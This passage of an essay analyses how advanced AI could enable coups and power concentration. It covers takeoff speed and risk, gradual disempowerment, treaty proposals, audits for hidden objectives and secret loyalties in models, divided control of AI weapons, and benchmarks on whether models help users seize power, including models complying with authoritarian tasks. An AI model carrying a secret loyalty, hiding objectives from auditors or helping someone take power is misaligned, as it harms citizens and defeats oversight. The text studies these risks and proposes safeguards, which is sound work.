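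| Annual risk | Length of takeoff | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 8% throughout | 1.5 years | 11% |
| 2% throughout | 8 years | 15% |
| 2% at first, halving every two years | 8 years | 5% |
| 2% at first, doubling every four years | 8 years | 29% |

These numbers are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them. Slowing down reduces the total risk only if the annual risk falls by a larger factor than the period grows, so extra time does not help unless people use it to make a coup less likely. Eight years is 5.3 times as long as a year and a half, so the average annual risk has to fall from 8 percent to below 1.5 percent. If the annual risk kept halving every two years, even an endless takeoff would carry a total risk of less than 6 percent, and most of that would come in the first few years.

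For simplicity, the example assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, but this may be wrong. Davidson thinks the danger ends when AI systems that protect the balance of power are running the government, the army and the economy. A fast takeoff could finish before then, leaving the country still in danger with superintelligence already in use. Counting the years after takeoff would make the fast case look worse.

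### Change too gradual to resist

The risk could rise over time because of ordinary politics as well as AI. Davidson thinks even AI much weaker than the kind he mainly worries about could help a leader with surveillance, censorship and other forms of democratic backsliding. Forethought expects AI to cause job losses and bitter new disputes, and notes that researchers have linked such upheaval to both coups and backsliding. In a slow takeoff the upheaval would be milder in any one year, but it could continue through several elections.

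*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most thorough argument that gradual progress can be dangerous. It argues that economies and states serve people's interests fairly well because people influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need human work and thought to function. A government or company that let its people starve would soon have no workers or customers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent.

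If AI became a better substitute for people in nearly all work, both kinds of influence would weaken, much as in Hadshar's scenario, where elections continue but a small group makes the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues add that each loss of influence makes other losses harder to stop. Voters might push for laws that protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would use the money to influence the law and public opinion. Firms that kept people in charge for longer would lose business to those that did not.

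In the milder version of this process, which the paper calls "relative" disempowerment, people keep a good standard of living but have less and less say in what the economy does, and they are unlikely to revolt over that.

The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require anyone to want power, and it need not end in a coup. They are at least as worried that AI systems will end up in control as that a few people will. The process matters for coups because it would remove people's means of resistance before anyone tried to seize the state. A president who cancelled an election in 2038 might face a population that had been comfortable, unemployed and politically weak for several years.

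The argument is mostly theoretical, and the steady labour share counts against expecting such a change from technology in general. Earlier machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks. Kulveit and colleagues agree with this but argue that AI is different because it could do almost all mental work. That is plausible for the AI this debate concerns, but past data cannot confirm it. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. If they are right about that, the annual risk in a slow takeoff would not fall by itself.

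Gradual change can meet resistance, as Orbán's defeat showed, but Hungary still depended on the work of the people who voted him out.

### Time for an autocracy to catch up

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that if companies like his do not build quickly enough, "the authoritarian countries could win". *The Speed Dilemma*, by sevdeawesome, quotes him as also fearing catastrophe if they build too quickly. A rival catching up would partly help reduce the risk of a coup, because a country with a strong competitor does not have AI dominance. Whoever seized power there would gain less and would still have to deal with another powerful country.

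A slower takeoff is harmful if it lets an autocracy overtake every other country in AI. The autocracy's ruler would not need a coup to control the leading AI, because few people could stop him already. A slowdown could therefore lower the risk of a coup in Washington but raise the chance that one person in Beijing dominates the world.

How likely this is depends on who slows down. If the United States stopped for a year and China continued at its own pace, a seven-month lead would disappear. Kokotajlo believes that Chinese progress relies so heavily on American progress that slowing the United States would slow China too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This plan is very risky because it is unclear how much of China's progress comes from the United States.

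### Technical limits and company restraint

AI progress could slow without anyone deciding that it should, if researchers run out of data, chips or good ideas. This kind of slowdown would need no inspectors and give nobody new legal powers. It would probably affect every developer, so those who were behind could catch up. No government can order it, but it looks like the kind of slowdown with the lowest risk of a coup.

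A slower takeoff also would not determine who controls AI. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), treats speed and centralisation as separate questions, so gradual progress can happen with one dominant developer or with many. Even if AI stopped improving once it could automate a tax office, it could still help a head of government remove the checks on his power.

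Companies can also hold back voluntarily, and the effect depends on whether they delay development or only release. When OpenAI paused parts of its development, it delayed its own access to better models along with everyone else's. If a company finishes a model and postpones only the release, its leaders have exclusive access for longer. Forethought expects that greater concern about safety could lengthen these release delays.

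A pause by one company also shifts influence to its competitors. This reduces the power of the leaders who paused, which helps if they posed the threat, but it rewards less cautious rivals. A shared pause would avoid this shift.

### A treaty with China

Plan A would bind both countries at once. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as basically an arms control deal, which would give each country time to become confident that its systems are safe without fearing that the other would race ahead. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that its supporters want to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the other would check that it did. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant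 to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. Companies would publish nearly everything about their research except the model weights. Kokotajlo argues that this openness would help prevent abuses of power because people could see what values a company was putting into its AI.

Kokotajlo thinks the danger of a coup is itself a reason for Americans to want such a deal. A president could not use nuclear weapons to become dictator, since threatening to bomb American cities would not win a domestic dispute. He says superintelligence, by contrast, would be extremely effective in "internal political struggles" as well as against other countries. A deal would also reduce the foreign threat that a head of government could cite when asking for obedient robots.

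But a slowdown needs enforcement, which gives governments new powers. Under Plan A, officials would decide which customers may receive AI chips and which data centres may operate. A president who could withdraw a licence could pressure a company that refused to build AI loyal to him, much as the Pentagon used its purchasing power against Anthropic. Foreign inspectors might notice if American AI put the president above the law, but they might also decide that keeping quiet would benefit their own government more.

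The necessary controls could become stricter over time. Alexander points out that chips and algorithms get better every year, so AI that now requires a data centre the size of a city might one day require only a university's computers. Stopping people from training it could then take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Countries might also cheat. Plan A assumes that China might hide 1.5 percent of its chips, and calculates that China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. For both reasons, Alexander wants countries to finish what they need to do within a decade or two.

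A treaty might collapse much sooner. By Alexander's count, the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, while the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades. If an AI treaty failed, the race would resume with far more chips than before, so takeoff could be faster than if there had been no slowdown. Kokotajlo thinks there could be ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. If that cut the doubling time from three months to one, a six-month lead would grow from a factor of 4 to a factor of 64.

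Under Plan A, the countries would respond by destroying the data centres built since the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no less drastic procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works, and governments disagree about whether to allow it. The plan does not establish a court or a vote to decide. This is a serious gap, because treaties usually face many small disputes before they face one that ends them.

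Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. In September, Axios quoted the Treasury's view: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The US and Chinese governments have since discussed AI at the highest level but have announced no agreement to slow it down.

### When one government takes control

A government could also slow AI by taking over the companies that build it. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that a deal with China might lead to such a takeover anyway. The reader writes that politicians who believed superintelligence was close and dangerous would be unlikely to leave it in private hands, and that promising to take over unpopular AI companies could win votes. The reader cites the Defense Production Act as one possible legal basis. That is an optimistic reading of the law, but Hegseth has threatened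 to use the same act against Anthropic, so the idea is not far-fetched.

Government control would probably leave only one developer, and Forethought warns that it could give that developer a lead of many years. This can outweigh the benefit of slower progress. With private companies racing, capability might double every three months and the leader might be six months ahead. That is two doublings, so its AI would be 4 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If a national project slowed the doubling time to twelve months but was three years ahead of anyone outside it, its lead would be three doublings, or a factor of 8. The people in charge of the project would have twice the advantage over everyone else, even though AI would be improving at a quarter of the speed.

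A ban on private development with an exception for national security would have much the same effect. Companies would stop, the public would have only older models, and the military and intelligence agencies would continue in secret. Most AI research in the country would have ended, so supporters could truthfully call the ban a pause, but the head of government would be one of the few people with access to any newer systems.

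## Safeguards that would have to be ready in time

AI will probably take over most AI research first, then much of the government's office work, and weapons last, because it is far better at coding than at controlling robots. Each step gives someone a new way to seize power, so the safeguards for each step would have to be ready before it happens. If the safeguards for AI research were late, the later safeguards would be weaker too. For example, if automated researchers gave one generation of AI a secret loyalty, the systems they designed later could have the same loyalty, including those used in the ministries and the army.

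The first deadline may be close, since the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027. Most of the safeguards in the table come from Forethought.

| Needed before AI … | Safeguard | Coup it makes harder | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| does most AI research | Independent audits and shared control of training | One by company leaders using secret loyalties | Company leaders, unless a law requires it |
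| does most AI research | Legislative oversight of AI projects | One by a company, a head of government or both | A legislative majority, or an executive that keeps the projects secret |
| staffs government | AI that follows the law and serves no party | An executive coup through the administration | The head of government, by buying different AI |
| staffs government | Strong models for legislature, courts and opposition | Any that depends on exclusive access | The company, or an executive that restricts the models |
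| controls weapons | Several independent suppliers | One by a supplier's leaders | The defence ministry |
| controls weapons | No single commander over enough machines | An executive or military coup | The head of government, unless a law forbids it |

### Before AI does most AI research

The researchers who train a model are the most likely to notice a chief executive tampering with it. Other people who could notice tampering have to be in place before AI replaces those researchers.

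One possible safeguard is an alignment audit, in which outsiders investigate whether a model has hidden objectives. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. Forethought wants auditors to have access to the weights and training data, and ideally also to the training code and a record of every change to it. Four teams are a small sample, though, and a company whose AI was far ahead of its auditors' AI could probably hide an objective much better.

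Other controls make a secret loyalty harder to insert. A company can put different teams in charge of different stages of training and have several people review all the code. It can also take a digital fingerprint of a finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and store copies in several places.

These controls have to bind the chief executive too. Suppose a large training run needs five signatures, and each signatory has an independent 20 percent chance of agreeing to something improper. The chance that all five agree is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. If the chief executive picks the five, that chance could be close to 100 percent, so who appoints the signatories matters more than how many there are.

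The automated researchers could also refuse to build secret loyalties. But honest research can look like an attempt to build them, as the experiment by Marks and his colleagues did. Forethought suggests allowing such work but logging it, so that reviewers can check it against the official duties of the person who requested it.

A plotter who could use a model that never refuses might not need one with a secret loyalty. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes Claude Mythos as the version of Anthropic's Fable 5 model without safeguards, which Anthropic offered privately to trusted organisations. Such versions have good uses, including cyber defence. Forethought suggests allowing access to them only through a system that logs every request or requires several people's permission, or not training them at all.

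Company leaders could drop nearly all these controls unless somebody outside was watching. Forethought therefore wants companies to tell legislators what their unreleased models can do, who is using computing power, how much they are using, and for what purpose. It wants this information to go to legislators from every major party, because a president's own party may not want to investigate him. Legislators would also need staff who can judge what companies tell them, but the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help if a company gave false information.

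### The White House Accord

The nearest thing to a national system of audits in December 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company should set up:

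1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The text set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they "will aim to" hold the first board review by then too. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have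 no deadline for finishing.

Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". The text does leave room for later laws.

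A White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, follows up on the accord. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and is now building a system for companies to report breaches and hacks. At a meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting.

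The accord could make a coup by a company slightly harder, because more people would examine each model. Much depends on how independent the board is. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds most of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors. The accord does almost nothing about an executive coup, since everyone on the task force works for the president. The accord lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems as specific dangers. An auditor could treat a secret loyalty as a failure of alignment, but would have to think to look for one.

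### Before AI staffs the government

When the White House gave IRS Commissioner Johnnie Walters a list of Nixon's opponents, he locked it in a safe and did not act on it. An AI doing his job would need a rule that made it refuse too. Forethought proposes that government AI follow the law, obey only orders that fit the official purpose of the institution it works for, and never serve the interests of a party or a person. Institutions that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions, need these rules most.

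Requiring AI to follow the law would not be enough to stop backsliding. Chávez's majority enlarged Venezuela's supreme court by passing a law, and a law-abiding AI would have processed the appointments. The rule against serving a party might have helped, but the system would have had to recognise a legal reform as partisan, and people also disagree about which reforms are partisan.

Deciding what an AI should do when the law is unclear is also hard. It could try to work out what the people who wrote its rules intended, but they could have kept some of their intentions secret. It could predict what a court or committee would decide, but the committee could use the AI to take power itself. People obey courts today partly because the rulings are reasonable, and soldiers would probably ignore a court that declared itself the government. An AI could also interpret the text on its own, but it might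 accept a loophole that nobody had foreseen. Forethought does not settle on any of these options. It most firmly advises testing the AI in advance on an enormous number of strange cases, including absurd ones. This would help with the cases that testers think of, but a head of government with a very good legal adviser would look for cases they had missed.

He could also avoid the problem by switching to another supplier's model, which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed a government can do. Forethought argued in 2025 that governments cannot change a supplier's terms of service by themselves. That is true of a signed contract, but it does not stop a government from switching. A law that set the same rules for every supplier would be much harder to avoid.

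### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules say

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". The most important rules override any instruction from a user or business customer, and even messages from OpenAI. When two of these rules conflict, the model should do nothing. That default is sensible in a tax office, where an improper order would not be carried out, but in an army it could leave the machines idle while a plotter seized the capital.

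Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published on 22 January 2026, deals with coups more directly. Anthropic writes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. Claude should regard itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. It should consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means such as winning an election, whether voters, courts and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. However, the constitution covers only general-use models, so a specialised military model could have different rules.

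Anthropic relies more on its models' judgement than OpenAI does. OpenAI explains in *our approach to the model spec* that it wants models to follow a chain of command even when some people disagree with the result. Fixed rules are easier to test but also easier to get around, while judgement could cover situations nobody planned for, provided the model's judgement is good.

Neither approach binds the company, which can rewrite its rules or train a model without them. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the spec.

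Forethought also proposes that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Anthropic does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough to let it report misconduct to outsiders on its own initiative. A company could still set up an approved channel for such alerts, preferably one that reaches others besides the chief executive.

### Do models refuse to help?

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. It also included 192 requests that models often refuse for other reasons.

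| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Comparison requests that shift no power | 20.3% |

Of the requests that shift power, all 24 models most often refused those in which the user wanted to take it from someone else. The refusal rate for these requests rose from 13.8 percent when the target was an individual to 41.3 percent when it was a whole society. The models therefore seem to draw roughly the distinction that matters for coups. They were also more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This might hamper a plotter who delegated the work to AI, though an agent could pose as a person.

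A low refusal rate is not necessarily a failure here, because the requests mention no illegal methods and some of the goals are ordinary, like a promotion that would displace the boss. The test records only the first answer, so a persistent user might get more help. The models also answered without reasoning first, and an early check on eight of them suggested that reasoning makes refusals rarer.

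A plotter refused by one model can also try others, and needs only one capable model to comply. If five models each had an independent 41.3 percent chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 1 percent of the time. The real figure would be higher because models tend to refuse the same requests.

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* used much more blatant requests. In March 2026 he gave five models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian rulers, at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent.

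At the hardest level, Hall asked for routine changes to software with an openly authoritarian purpose, and all five models nearly always complied. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning the database's purpose. This is the most worrying result for automated government, because an AI working in a ministry would mostly receive small technical tasks and rarely hear about the overall plan. Other AI models did the scoring, and Hall had not yet compared their scores with human ratings.

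According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic has since used Hall's test to train and evaluate its models, and Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it. Training on a published test can raise the score without making a model more reliable elsewhere, so the newsletter calls for new scenarios that stay secret.

Asking models about their political views is a poor substitute for such tests. The benchmark *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models and found that all of them agreed with many authoritarian statements in questionnaires but gave far fewer authoritarian answers in realistic tasks.

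All these results come from models as ordinary customers use them. As Hall points out, they can't show what a company's leaders or a government could do with special access.

### Strong models for legislators, courts and the opposition

If a head of government has superhuman legal and strategic advice from AI, the people who are supposed to check him need advice of similar quality. Forethought's rule is that they should get the same level of access to AI as he and the AI company's executives. This would make it harder for anyone to stage a coup that relied on exclusive access.

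How widely AI should be shared depends on what it can do. Forethought proposes making AI for strategy and general office work public wherever possible. AI for finding software flaws would go first to the people who protect critical systems, and AI for research would go to a company's employees and auditors. AI for weapons design would not be shared widely, but several branches of government would oversee its use.

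Access also has to include computing power. An opposition party that could run a hundred copies of a model would be badly outmatched by a government running a million copies of the same one.

In 2026 the executive branch was getting earlier access to the strongest models. A presidential order in June set up a voluntary 30-day window in which national security agencies can examine the models with the greatest cyber abilities, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The agencies cannot block a release, but the executive can cut off access afterwards. It did so that month with an export order against Anthropic's two strongest models, only three days after Fable 5's public release. The government had a real security concern, but a president could give the same reason for keeping a strong model away from his opponents.

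BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* describes principles in which OpenAI promises to resist any concentration of control over AI. The promise is useful, but it doesn't give courts or opposition parties a right to use a model. A law could guarantee them that right and the money to use the model.

### Before AI controls weapons

If a single company supplied all of a country's military AI, and that AI were secretly loyal to the company's leaders, they could take control of the entire automated army. Forethought recommends using several suppliers so that no single one can bring about a coup. The suppliers must also use different AI to design their machines, since otherwise whoever controlled the shared AI could tamper with all the machines.

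Having several suppliers works less well against a president, who can play them off against one another. It also fails if the loyal machines stay idle while the others act. A tentative proposal from Forethought would partly solve this by barring autonomous weapons from ever firing on the country's own citizens, but allowing them to fight foreign invaders and other AI systems on its territory. Machines from honest suppliers could then resist a plotter's machines, and human soldiers would deal with human rebels. The country would have to keep a human army large enough for that task, even after machines had become cheaper and better at fighting.

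Command can be divided in two ways. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general could move a large force only through those officers. Or a large force could act together, but only after several people approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Either arrangement would make both executive and military coups harder. Under the first, a plotter who needed ten groups of machines would have to win over ten officers instead of giving one command. But those officers, like Singh's battalion commanders, might go along with a coup because each expected the others to.

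Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have an off-switch that people control and that works even if the AI malfunctions. Whoever held the switch would become very powerful, because they could use it to help a coup by turning off loyal weapons, as well as to stop one by turning off the plotter's. Several people should therefore have to agree before it is used.

In 2026 the Pentagon was planning to centralize its scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Congress could let that headquarters buy drones and train their operators but forbid it to command them in a domestic crisis. A statute would be more durable than a Pentagon policy, which a president can change.

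Requirements for human control of military AI address accidents and AI that escapes control, but they do little to prevent a coup, because an army of robots that obeyed a single person would meet them. Governments usually discuss military AI in terms of such control. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

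### Could a determined leader remove the safeguards?

The people these safeguards are meant to restrain often control them. A chief executive can dismiss a safety team, and a president whose party controls the legislature may be able to repeal a law.

Forethought replies that some safeguards protect other powerful people, who would resist losing them. A legislator with access to a strong model will notice if that access disappears. Safeguards that impose little burden are also harder to remove, because the leader cannot plausibly claim that they slow down urgent work. Even a failed attempt to defend the safeguards could alert people to the leader's plans.

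Davidson and his co-authors also argue that many leaders may be opportunists, who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years creating the chance. Suppose ten leaders would attempt a coup if they could easily gain control of the necessary AI, but seven of them would never try otherwise. Safeguards that denied them easy control would prevent those seven attempts, even if the other three leaders could get past them.

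Nobody knows what proportion of the people who might seize power are opportunists. Chávez was not one, since he attempted a coup, went to prison and then found another way to power. But Davidson describes ambitious people who take one reasonable-looking step after another, and they fit the argument well because they may not consciously decide to seize power until it is within reach. The argument seems strong enough to justify safeguards even if a determined leader could defeat them, though it gives little reassurance once such a leader is in office.

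### Bad laws and legitimate change

AI that always followed the law would also follow unjust laws. In 1955 black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, boycotted the city's segregated buses, and the authorities prosecuted their leaders under a state law against boycotts. An AI police force would presumably have made the arrests without the reluctance that human officers can feel.

Strictly following the law could even have prevented the US Constitution. The Articles of Confederation required every state to agree to any change, but the framers declared that nine of the thirteen would be enough. In 1974, Portuguese military officers overthrew a dictatorship in a coup that led to democracy. AI systems that refused to take part in any coup, or that defended the existing government, might have kept the dictatorship in power.

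The best reply is to limit what the AI is required to do. It can refuse to break the law without reporting or punishing everyone who does, and people can still decide whom to arrest and prosecute. In a democracy, voters can also replace bad laws through elections, as Hungarians did when they gave Magyar a majority large enough to change the constitution. This reply doesn't work in a dictatorship, where the law may forbid a change of government. Forethought wrote its recommendations for democracies, though it thinks many of the principles apply more broadly.

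A model's refusals can also serve rulers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examines how authoritarian control of information can carry over into which requests models refuse. A rule against "undermining the state" might stop a plotter in one country and a journalist in another. Safeguards should therefore protect elections, courts and the transfer of power rather than whoever is in government.

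### Do companies have the right to refuse?

Voters do not elect AI companies, and many people would object to a chief executive deciding which government orders to carry out. Hall describes this objection fairly. A request to improve the scoring of "citizen engagement" could come from an ordinary public service or a repressive one, and the model usually lacks the context to tell which. If models refused every request that might be misused, they would be useless for much legitimate government work.

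The objection is convincing for policy disputes but much weaker for plainly illegal orders. A government has no democratic right to cancel an election unlawfully, so a supplier that refuses to help is not overruling the voters. Legislators could remove most of the remaining difficulty by writing the rules themselves. Companies would then be following the law instead of imposing their own values, and a president who wanted an exception would have to ask the legislature. Courts would decide the doubtful cases, though perhaps too slowly.

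### The dangers of wider access

Each additional person with access to a dangerous model might misuse it or let it be stolen. If twenty institutions each held a copy, and each copy had an independent 2 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent.

They do not need their own copies, however, because they could use the model through a service that keeps the weights in one place and logs every request, with several parties reviewing the logs. Forethought argues that the danger of a coup falls sharply once a handful of independent institutions have access, whereas the danger from terrorists and foreign spies grows mainly as access spreads much further. For weapons and hacking, giving access to a limited number of institutions therefore looks better than either concentrating it in one group or opening it widely.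 There is little reason to restrict access to legal and political advice.

Whoever ran the AI service used by the opposition could read the opposition's requests or block its access at the critical moment. At least two competing companies should therefore provide access, under contracts that the executive cannot cancel.

### Can early preparation make up for a fast takeoff?

A country that prepared for a fast takeoff could in principle be safer from a coup than one that had a slow takeoff and did not use the time to prepare. In the earlier example, an eighteen-month takeoff with an annual risk of 8 percent carried a total risk of 11 percent, and an eight-year takeoff with a steady annual risk of 2 percent carried 15 percent. If safeguards that were ready in advance cut the annual risk in the fast case to 2 percent, the total would be 1 − exp(−0.02 × 1.5), or 3 percent.

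Legislators can do much of the work years ahead. They can pass procurement rules, divide command over future weapons, fund their own technical staff and give courts the right to use strong models. They can also write laws that take effect automatically when AI reaches a certain level in tests, so that no vote is needed during the takeoff. These laws would depend on companies reporting the test results honestly, which is another reason to have auditors in place first.

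Preparing for faults is much harder when the systems don't exist yet. Testers cannot check how a robot army responds to an illegal order before anyone has designed the robots, and a method that finds secret loyalties in today's models may fail on more capable ones. In a slow takeoff, testers could learn from the first few failures.

Audits also take time, and some safeguards can work in a fast takeoff only by slowing it down. If an audit lasted two months while capability doubled every month, the company would have AI four times as capable as the model being audited by the time the auditors reported. A law could forbid the company to use a new model for research until its audit was finished. If each generation took a month to develop, the law would lengthen that to three months, and the takeoff would be a third as fast.

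As long as nobody knows who will control the most powerful AI, even ambitious leaders have a reason to support limits, because a rival might get it. Once it is clear who is ahead, the people best placed to seize power will also have the most to gain from blocking safeguards, so extra time at that stage would not provide the same advantage as acting early.
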